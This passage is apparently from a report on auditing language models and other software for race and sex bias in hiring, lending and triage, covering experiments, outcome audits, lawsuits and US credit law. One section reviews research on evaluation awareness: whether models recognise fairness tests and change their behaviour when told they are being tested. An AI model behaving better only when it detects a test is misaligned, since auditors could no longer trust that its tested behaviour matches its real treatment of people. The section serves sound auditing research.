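Charitable appeals differ from loan files, so Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with publicly available weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). They paired each of AgentFairBench's 12 invented profiles per domain with 40 names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes.

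The models rated each application from 1 to 5 and, in separate requests, made a yes-or-no decision (shortlist the candidate, approve the credit, or escalate the patient to urgent care). They also ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. In the obvious version of the ranking test, the four applications were identical except for the names, which came from four racial groups. In the disguised version, the applications also differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each place in the list.

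The study's 36 planned comparisons covered Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction. The main test, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

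A small rating advantage for Black applicants remains plausible. Applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, and both confidence intervals excluded zero before correction for multiple tests. The lending estimate is about three standard errors from zero, which would have been convincing in a study with only one test. In triage, the difference was only 0.003 points.

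In the yes-or-no results for hiring, the gap between Black and white applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The narrow interval suggests that names hardly ever changed a decision, but each domain had only 12 distinct profiles. If few of those profiles were borderline, the test was unlikely to detect a bias that affects only borderline applicants.

### What the null result excludes

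An equivalence test helps to tell a fair model from a test too weak to find a gap. The auditor decides beforehand how large a gap would matter, which is called the margin, and then checks whether the data rule out a gap that large. If the estimated gap is $\hat d$, its standard error is $s$ and the margin is $m$, the data rule it out at the usual 5% level when

$$|\hat d|+1.645\,s<m.$$

The left-hand side is the equivalence bound. Roughly speaking, it is the largest gap, in either direction, that the data still allow.

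Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as their margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. For hiring ratings, the estimate was 0.047 with a standard error of 0.023, which gives an upper bound of about 0.084, just inside the margin. The data therefore exclude a rating advantage as large as Lukk's but fit an advantage half that size quite well. The lending and triage ratings also exclude the published effect.

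The rankings were much less precise. The first 150 sets of hiring applications gave a bound of 0.174 positions, far outside the margin. After seeing this, the researchers added 600 more sets, and the bound fell to 0.052. They did not add sets in lending or triage. In lending, the ranking test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.132 positions or more, about twice the published effect. In triage the figure was 0.232, about three and a half times that effect. In either domain, the test could easily have missed a ranking penalty of the size Lukk found.

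Even the hiring result is narrower than it seems. The equivalence test compared Black applicants with white ones, but its ranking margin came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the test didn't directly address the effect used to set its margin. Allowing ties may also have removed an effect that appears when a model must rank people in strict order.

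The researchers checked their method in two other ways, but both checks were inconclusive. They planted disparities in the triage rankings and clearly recovered those of 0.25 and 0.50, but not those of 0.05 and 0.10. They also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Both effects were in the same direction as the published ones, but both intervals included zero.

Names were the only signal of race, and the researchers didn't measure whether the models inferred race from them. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, names produced a much smaller approval gap than stated race, so a null result from names is weak evidence about files that reveal race more clearly. The null result does agree with other recent work on names. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a résumé study of 30,384 evaluations that found almost no effect of race or gender, apart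 from small effects for some combinations of model and context.

### List position and wording

The advantage of being listed first was comparable in size to the largest demographic effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. In the disguised rankings, the first-listed application gained 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the difference between those two figures is not statistically clear.

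An applicant's position in a list can become a fairness problem once a model is deployed. If a lender's software lists applicants alphabetically, a model that favours the top of the list will disadvantage any group whose surnames tend to come late in the alphabet, even if the model ignores the names themselves. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring, ran every comparison twice, with the two résumés swapped, and averaged the results. This keeps position from affecting the estimate of bias, but it protects applicants only if the deployed system does the same.

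Vohra and Ravikiran also at first mistook an error in their own test for a large effect of wording. Under one rephrased instruction, Black job applicants averaged 3.01 and white applicants 3.43, but the researchers had mistakenly assigned weaker applications to the Black names. When they compared the same applications under the original wording, the averages were 2.96 and 3.39, and the rephrasing made no detectable difference.

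Some results hold when the prompt changes. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that Gaebler's team found a slight advantage for women and minority applicants across 11 models, and that it remained when the researchers changed the prompt or removed the interview transcripts. But GPT-4o's gender gaps in insurance claims changed with what the prompt included.

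### Whether models recognise a fairness test

Vohra and Ravikiran tested how the models interpreted these requests by showing each model, in a new session, a request it had already answered and asking what the request was for. They asked once with five options and once as an open question. The ranking tests included two controls. In one, the applications were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. In the other, a placebo, the applications differed in quality but all the names came from one racial group.

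| What differed | All four tied | Called a fairness test (options) | Called a fairness test (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Hobby or neighbourhood only | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and quality | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality only | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models nearly always identified the obvious test. The 70% figure for the disguised test is misleading, because the models gave the same answer slightly more often for the placebo, which contained no racial contrast. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option apparently suggested the answer. The open question gives a more believable figure of 2% for the disguised test.

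In the hobby control, the models ranked applicants with different hobbies equally as reliably as they did applicants of different races, which also weakens the idea that they tie applicants of different races in order to look fair. But they described the hobby test as a fairness test just as often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of reading four otherwise identical files. It does show that an obvious ranking test is useless for measuring bias, since every applicant ties.

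*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that a model's answer to a question asked afterwards doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while doing the original task.

### Whether recognition changes decisions

If models behave better when they recognise a test, audits will make them look fairer than they are. The closest evidence on bias comes from *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025), in which six open models chose pronouns for people described only by a physical feature, such as long hair. The models used "they" more and "he" less when the prompt mentioned gender or contained instructions typical of a test. Small changes like these to two published bias tests shifted the results and sometimes reversed them.

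Gao and Kreiss don't think a model has to be aware of being tested for this to happen. Text that discusses gender explicitly probably uses "they" more often, and a model trained on such text would reproduce the pattern. Either way, the problem for an auditor is that a prompt that looks like a bias test can produce answers that ordinary prompts would not.

Most other experiments measure refusals rather than bias. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four open models that a conversation was a scored safety test, and refusals of harmful requests rose by 13.8 percentage points. A notice that responses were logged for service quality raised refusals by only 2.5 points. This is good evidence that an explicit notice changes behaviour, but an auditor who swaps names on a loan file gives no such notice.

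It is also unclear whether the idea of a test causes the extra caution. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that compliance with harmful requests fell by 4.8 points when they told 35 open models that a grader would assess their response, and by 5.8 points when they told the models that the situation was real. If the models were behaving better only because they expected to be assessed, the second message should not have reduced compliance.

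Looking inside a model doesn't settle whether it recognises a test either. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a simple classifier on one model's activations to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The classifier had mostly learned to detect format, since it labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in the format of exam questions. Training it on a better mix of examples cut that error to 7.2%. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar internal signal in all six models they studied. But no model showed signs of awareness in more than 6.1% of its answers, and the signal barely predicted which answers would show them.

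Two findings on decisions about people count against test recognition as a general explanation. First, stating an applicant's race makes a test far more obvious than a name does, yet GPT-4 Turbo was most biased when race was stated. Second, the null results of Vohra and Ravikiran come from single applications and disguised rankings. When asked openly, the models described these as fairness tests 0% and 2% of the time, respectively. Those figures are lower limits on recognition, and GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so recognition could still matter for newer ones. An auditor could test this directly and cheaply by sending a current model the same pairs of loan files with and without a notice that they are part of a fairness audit, then comparing the gaps in its decisions.

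### What a credible experiment should report

A reader of an audit needs enough detail to tell a fair model from a weak test. At a minimum, the auditor should report:

- The exact model version, the date, the settings and the full prompt. *Auditing a Moving Target* recommends a version record for every response and a new audit whenever the model changes, because suppliers give between zero and six months' notice.
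- Results in the answer format that the deployed system uses, and in at least one other. A lender that decides applications one at a time learns little from a ranking test.
- The signal of group membership, and how often the model could identify the group from it.
- The number of distinct cases, how many were close to the cut-off, and whether each group's files were equally strong.
- The noise floor and, for rankings, the effect of list position.
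- How often the model called the task a fairness test in answer to an open question, with a placebo for comparison.
- How closely the cases resemble real files. Morla and colleagues cite evidence that instructions against bias worked on bare hiring cases but failed once the cases contained realistic detail.
- The margin, the reason for choosing it, the equivalence bound, and whether the analysis could recover a planted disparity as small as the margin. For lending, the margin should be in percentage points of approvals, so that readers can see what it means for applicants. A bound of half a point would still allow 500 extra denials for every 100,000 applications from the affected group.

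## What records of real decisions can show

An auditor needs the company's logs to find out who actually gets loans and whether those people repay, because experiments only show how a model reacts when an auditor alters a case. Auditors usually compare approval rates between groups, adjust for legitimate differences such as income, and then compare later outcomes, such as defaults or hospital admissions.

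Each of these steps can mislead. Researchers know about the pitfalls from older software and human decisions, because there is no known outcome audit of a language model in live use.

### Comparing and adjusting approval rates

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records of nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of roughly 9 percentage points before rounding. Regulators often express such a gap as an adverse impact ratio, which here is the approval rate for Black applicants divided by the rate for white applicants, or about 0.89.

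Neither figure accounts for risk, and Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average. When Bhutta and colleagues adjusted for credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, county, lender and the recommendation of the lender's underwriting software, the gap in denial rates fell to 2 percentage points.

Those 2 points could reflect discrimination, or a risk factor that lenders saw but the records left out, a problem called omitted-variable bias. Bhutta and colleagues checked for the second possibility using recommendations from underwriting software, which can't use race or neighbourhood. Among applicants who looked identical in the records, the software was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants, so they must have differed from the others in something the records lacked, such as savings. The least strict lenders also had almost no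 gap. The researchers conclude that 2 points overstates the role of disparate treatment.

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, also found that gaps in approvals and prices shrank after adjustment, but they judged the remaining gaps economically meaningful. The two conclusions are compatible, because a gap of 2 percentage points is small compared with the original 9 but still means 2,000 extra denials for every 100,000 Black applicants.

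An auditor of a language model shouldn't copy this adjustment in full. If the auditor compares only applicants who got the same recommendation from the model, the result won't show any bias in the recommendation itself.

### How an adjustment can hide discrimination

Adjusting for any proxy for race can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants from neighbourhood A and 90% from neighbourhood B, although people in both repay equally well. If 80% of Black applicants live in A and 80% of white applicants live in B, and the rest of each group live in the other neighbourhood, the lender approves 58% of Black applicants and 82% of white ones. An auditor who adjusts for neighbourhood finds no gap, because Black and white applicants have the same approval rate within each neighbourhood.

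*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 began to require a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded most of its Black employees, and the US Supreme Court ruled it unlawful in 1971 because a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A statistician who adjusted for diplomas would have removed part of the disparity the court was judging.

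So an auditor who adjusts for too little may find discrimination that isn't there, and one who adjusts for too much may miss discrimination that is. Jung and colleagues propose adjusting for risk alone. The auditor uses all the available information, including race, to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, $\mu$. The auditor then fits

$$\log\frac{P(\text{approve})}{1-P(\text{approve})}=\theta_{\text{group}}+g(\mu),$$

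where $g$ is a flexible curve and $\theta_{\text{group}}$ measures how differently the lender treats two groups at the same risk. Neighbourhood now counts only as far as it predicts repayment. When Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York, racial gaps in searches were substantially larger than an ordinary regression suggested. The method still depends on good risk estimates, so they also test how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the result.

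### Whether approved applicants repay

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination by comparing outcomes. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender may be approving only exceptionally safe Black applicants. This outcome test doesn't require a list of the factors a lender may legitimately consider. But it relies on average repayment rates, and discrimination happens at the margin, where a lender decides whether to accept one more applicant.

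In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender approves everyone above 90%, whatever their race. Black borrowers then repay 99% of the time and white borrowers 95%, so the outcome test points to discrimination even though the lender used the same cut-off for everyone. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) found that the test can also give misleading results on real data from 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

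Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, suggest that an auditor combine the two comparisons and report discrimination only if a group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. They prove that at least one of the comparisons must be correct, so if both agree, the conclusion is correct. The proof's main condition is that the group's share of applicants either keeps rising or keeps falling as the chance of repayment rises.

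The condition can fail if lenders can predict repayment more accurately for one group than for another. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a lender applies the same 50% cut-off to everyone and approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other. Approved borrowers in the first group repay 62% of the time, compared with 67% in the second. The combined test would wrongly report discrimination against the second group. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school and criminal justice.

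An auditor can check interest rates for bias by comparing how profitable each group's loans were. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a US online lender whose software, a conventional machine-learning model, set prices without human involvement. If the software priced risk accurately, each group's loans should have been about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for other racial groups.

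This suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers too little. The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own from the same inputs. Their score overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. An earlier draft, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, also showed that among borrowers paying the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than white ones.

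The software had no access to sex or race, so changing a sex label could not have shown that women were overcharged. Adding sex and race to the model would have corrected the prices, but US law forbids this as disparate treatment.

### Applicants with no outcome

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, treat the rest fairly, and still pass a test based on profits. Risk estimates have the same weakness, because they come from data on people who got loans and may not hold for people who didn't.

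One solution is to use differences between human decision-makers. If a lender assigns applications to its staff more or less at random, a lenient examiner and a strict one see similar applicants. The extra applicants the lenient examiner approves are the marginal cases, and an auditor can estimate how profitable they were by comparing the two examiners' loans. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues used this method in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* and found bias against immigrants and older applicants. The bias appeared in long-run profits but not in the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate its examiners, so an auditor relying on that measure would have missed it.

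A lender that runs every application through one language model has no lenient and strict examiners to compare. It could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, and track whether they repay. Some would default, but the lender would learn how often the model's refusals are wrong for each group.

Triage is easier in this respect, because hospitals eventually examine most patients whatever their rating, although outcomes there still depend partly on care.

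### Why error rates differ between groups

Even with complete outcomes, an auditor can't expect every measure of fairness to agree. Suppose a model flags loan applicants it expects to default. Four quantities describe its results in each group:

- The base rate $p$ is the share of applicants who would default.
- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged applicants who would default.
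- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters the model fails to flag.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good borrowers it flags.

The first three determine the fourth. Among $N$ applicants, the model correctly flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,pN$. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ good borrowers gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, made well known:

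$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

The model could have a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in two groups of 3,000 applicants each, even though their base rates are 20% and 10%.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 600 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 420 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 280 | 140 |
| Good borrowers | 2,400 | 2,700 |
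| False positive rate | 11.7% | 5.2% |

A good borrower in the first group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second, even though flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups and the model misses the same share of defaulters in each. The false positive rates can be equal only if precision or the false negative rate differs between the groups, or if the model makes no false positives.

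Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk scores were equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true, which was possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

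A gap in false positive rates is therefore weak evidence that a model treats groups differently. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that the rate can fall when more low-risk people enter the pool, even if the same people are wrongly flagged. But the gap can still matter. If a flag leads to a refusal, good borrowers in the first group are refused more often than those in the second, and Chouldechova shows how such a gap can produce disparate impact. A lender usually couldn't calculate these rates from its own logs, because it refuses most of the people it flags and can't see whether they would have repaid.

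### Estimating race from a surname and address

All these comparisons require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. US mortgage lenders record race, but the law bars lenders from collecting it for other loans. Auditors and regulators therefore estimate it, commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For surname $s$ and neighbourhood $g$, the probability that a person belongs to race $r$ is

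$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}.$$

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then $0.4\times3$ to $0.6\times1$, or two to one, which is a 67% chance.

Mistakes in these estimates usually make the difference between groups look smaller than it is. For example, a lender might deny 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants. If 20% of the people labelled Black are white and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the auditor will see denial rates of 18% and 10.5%, a gap of 7.5 points instead of 10.

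That calculation assumes that mislabelled people are typical of their true group, and they may not be. BISG is more likely to miss Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If those applicants are richer than average, the people it does label Black will be poorer than average, and the gap could look too large. If the model under audit also uses addresses, the auditor may mistake an effect of neighbourhood for an effect of race.

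Coots and colleagues estimated race with BISG and gender from first names. They got similar results whether they divided each borrower among several groups according to the estimated probabilities or assigned each one to the most likely group. This is reassuring about the counting method, but both versions use the same probabilities, so comparing them can't reveal errors in those probabilities.

### A race-blind score with the wrong target

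The best-known audit of this kind is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. They had the software's scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large hospital.

The software did not use race as an input, so an audit that swapped race labels would have found a flip rate of zero. Its scores were also well calibrated as predictions of each patient's medical costs in the following year. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

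But the programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, and cost is a poor measure of need. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients faced more obstacles to getting care. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. *EQUITRIAGE* found that a triage model could be well calibrated on hospital admissions and still disadvantage women. In this programme, calibration didn't protect Black patients because the score was calibrated to cost rather than need.

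Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation assumed perfect knowledge of who was sicker, so a real model would produce a smaller increase. When they trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted costs and 26.7% for one that predicted chronic illness.

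To find the fault, the researchers needed to know what the software predicted and what later happened to the patients, but they didn't need to inspect its internal calculations. Aljohani and colleagues trained a language model to copy nurses' past ratings for children's triage. A hospital that did this could make the same mistake if the ratings understate some patients' needs.

### Measuring nurses' bias with a language model

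A model's tendency to copy past decisions can also help an auditor. Organisations often want to know whether their staff's mistakes fall mainly on one group. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) notes that they rarely have a record of what the correct decision would have been. In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a language model to imitate nurses and then running a paired-case experiment on the model.

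Researchers used 144,888 adult visits to the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital from 2016 to 2021, leaving out sex-specific conditions and the most urgent cases. They trained a language model on half the visits. On the other half, it gave the same triage rating as the nurse about two-thirds of the time (weighted kappa 0.72). A second language model then rewrote each test case with the patient's sex changed.

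Changing the patient's recorded sex altered 8.4% of ratings. When a man's record became a woman's, the rating became less urgent more often than it became more urgent, by 1.3 percentage points. When a woman's record became a man's, the net shift was 0.8 points towards more urgent ratings. Guerra-Adames and colleagues add the two figures and report that women were 2.1 points more likely to get a less urgent rating. But these are two estimates of the same effect from different patients, so it makes more sense to average them, which gives about 1.1 points. That fits the average difference they report, 0.011 of a triage level. Averaging also halves their estimate of additional low ratings for women in France, from about 220,000 a year to about 110,000.

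A replication on records from a Boston hospital found an average shift of about 2.2 points, again against women. *EQUITRIAGE*, also using Boston records, found net gaps of 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.7 for Gemini 3 Flash. The samples differ, but a hospital should want this comparison between human and model decisions before replacing one with the other.

The bias could have come from the language model's earlier training rather than from the nurses. To check, the researchers trained a smaller model only on the hospital's records. It scored almost the same as the main model on one measure of asymmetry (1.0 against 1.1 points) and lower on another (0.4 against 1.0). Much of the bias therefore seems to come from the records, though earlier training may have added to it.

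In a test that left out the sex field and changed only the text, ratings shifted by more than 10 points in the same direction whether the note was changed to describe a man or a woman, so the rewriting itself must have affected the ratings. Averaging the estimated effect of sex across man-to-woman and woman-to-man rewrites cancels this kind of shift, which is another reason to prefer averaging. The method would also understate the bias if the nurses who wrote the notes described women's pain in milder words, because changing "she" to "he" would leave those words in place.

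An earlier paper by the group, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), found a larger bias when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more pain, and a smaller one when the nurse had more experience.

### When staff overrule the software

If a person can overrule the model, the final decisions mix the model's bias with the person's, and an auditor needs to separate them. The mortgage records allow this because they contain both the software's recommendation and the lender's decision. Bhutta and colleagues calculate that the gap between Black and white denial rates would have been about 9 percentage points even if lenders had followed the software every time. Among otherwise similar applicants, lenders were also more likely to deny minority applicants whom the software had approved and to approve white applicants whom it had rejected. Unrecorded risk may explain part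 of this difference too.

In the health programme, the software referred many patients to doctors for a decision, which gave the doctors a chance to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness, 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues say doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance ($p=0.83$).

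An auditor could study a triage model in the same way. Suppose it puts 100 men and 100 women in level 3, and nurses move 5 of the men and 12 of the women up to level 2. The nurses may be correcting a model that underrates the urgency of women's cases, or they may be favouring women themselves. Later diagnoses would help show which, if the hospital had kept the model's original ratings as well as the final ones.

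This evidence seems to be missing for language models in live use. The pilot of Shaked, the decision-support system in Haifa, found that clinicians used it less over time, which doesn't show whether they followed its advice equally for different groups of patients. Research on auditing deployed models has mostly used other methods. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), for example, uses only the answers that auditors collect by querying the model themselves, and disregards anything the company provides. That protects the auditor from doctored records, but it rules out any test that depends on who repaid a loan or who needed a hospital bed.

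## What investigations, lawsuits and regulators have found

Investigations and lawsuits have so far revealed little about language models. None of the three best-known US cases on automated lending and insurance decisions is known to involve a language model, and none has ended in a ruling that the software discriminated. Official cases should still be some of the best evidence of unfair decisions, because an attorney general or a court can order a company to hand over records that outside auditors never see.

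### Earnest's student loans

In July 2025, the lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the terms and allegations. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court tested them.

Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard, whose variables and weights staff chose because they expected them to predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The office alleges that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. It also alleges that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to replicate the earlier decisions, which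 could have passed on their bias. Until June 2023, Earnest also had a separate rule that automatically refused applicants without a green card, before anyone assessed whether they could repay.

The investigators' evidence included written policies and internal messages, and in some messages staff discussed individual underwriters' biases. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model, and Earnest had no practice of recording why they did so. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion was fair, but the officer never received one. The office also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. An auditor who could submit applications and see only the outputs could have changed just the applicant's college and found that it affected decisions, but could not have learned any of this.

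The settlement is weaker evidence about how much harm the model did. It gives no approval rates by race or estimate of the gap, and a company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The record-keeping it requires may be its most useful part for future auditors. For each application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it, the decision, the price and any later default. An auditor could use these records to compare outcomes between groups, and the attorney general can request the raw data.

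### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Plaintiffs in a proposed class action allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny patients care in skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealth says it began using the program in July 2019, years before insurers had today's language models.

The surviving legal claims allege that UnitedHealth broke its contract, not that it treated a group unfairly. UnitedHealth stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, and the patients say that software decided them. If the patients win, they will have shown that human review was missing, but not that the software was biased by race or sex.

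The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from other changes made at the same time. UnitedHealth disputes that the program makes coverage decisions.

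The order, issued in March 2026, gave the patients broad access to documents. UnitedHealth must produce:

- its policies on these claims since January 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether its purpose was to replace physicians' judgement
- the names of the people who developed it
- its internal AI review board's documents about the program
- performance and pay records for the staff who recommend care.

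But the court refused to order UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, rules, data and underlying medical guidelines, because it was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. It might have ruled differently on a discrimination claim, since the rules and data could show whether the program used a proxy. The case was ongoing in August 2026, when the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

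### State Farm's claims handling

A Black homeowner sued State Farm for racial discrimination in December 2022, and a second joined the case in March 2023. They allege that software for predicting fraudulent claims subjected Black policyholders to more paperwork and delay. In September 2023, a judge dismissed some of their claims but let a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act proceed. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that the homeowners "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities. The judge was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so her ruling is not evidence that the software was biased.

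Court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* show how hard it can be to identify the system in dispute. In February 2024, the judge supervising the exchange of evidence noted that neither the homeowners suing State Farm nor the court knew whether the alleged screening tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left claims data for the whole class to a later phase. In January 2025, the court denied the homeowners' motion to compel more evidence. The parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began.

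### Newer cases

LegalReader's *State Farm Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination* (2025) describes a newer suit in Alabama, in which a couple allege that State Farm used AI to discriminate against elderly, disabled and Black homeowners. The report doesn't identify the type of system. According to Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2026), several suits against property insurers now allege that claims software uses voices, names or credit scores as proxies. A language model could easily pick up on voices and names, but an allegation that an insurer used "AI" doesn't show that it used a language model.

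No court or regulator appears to have published a finding that a language model discriminated in a decision about a loan, an insurance claim or triage. This is weak evidence that the models are fair, because lawsuits are slow, the people affected may not know that software was involved, and most of the systems are new.

### US credit law in December 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending on grounds that now include race, sex, religion and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applies it through a set of rules called Regulation B. For decades, Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". Mondaq's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* quotes the old commentary, which in effect posed three questions:

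1. Does a neutral practice have a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group?
2. Does the practice meet a legitimate business need?
3. Could the lender meet that need as well in a way that causes less disparity?

Answering the first question requires records of decisions by group. The second requires evidence that the criterion predicts repayment, and the third requires building or finding an alternative and comparing its accuracy with that of the criterion. A racial gap alone was therefore never enough to prove a violation.

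In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test and added a statement that the Act does not recognise it. The change took effect on July 21. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, and Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

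Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair housing groups and two compliance firms filed the first in Washington in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments run until January 12, 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing association filed the second in October. The new rule therefore applies in December 2026, but the courts will decide whether its interpretation of the Act is correct.

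Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. Some state laws also recognise them. But if an auditor finds that a neutral rule burdens Black applicants for car loans or credit cards, the case against that rule under federal law is now much weaker.

An auditor can still use a paired-case experiment to look for disparate treatment. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's decisions changed when the prompt stated the applicant's race. Such a result might not prove that a lender using the model intended to discriminate, since the lender might not have known about the effect. A lender that kept using the model after seeing the audit would find it harder to argue that it didn't know.

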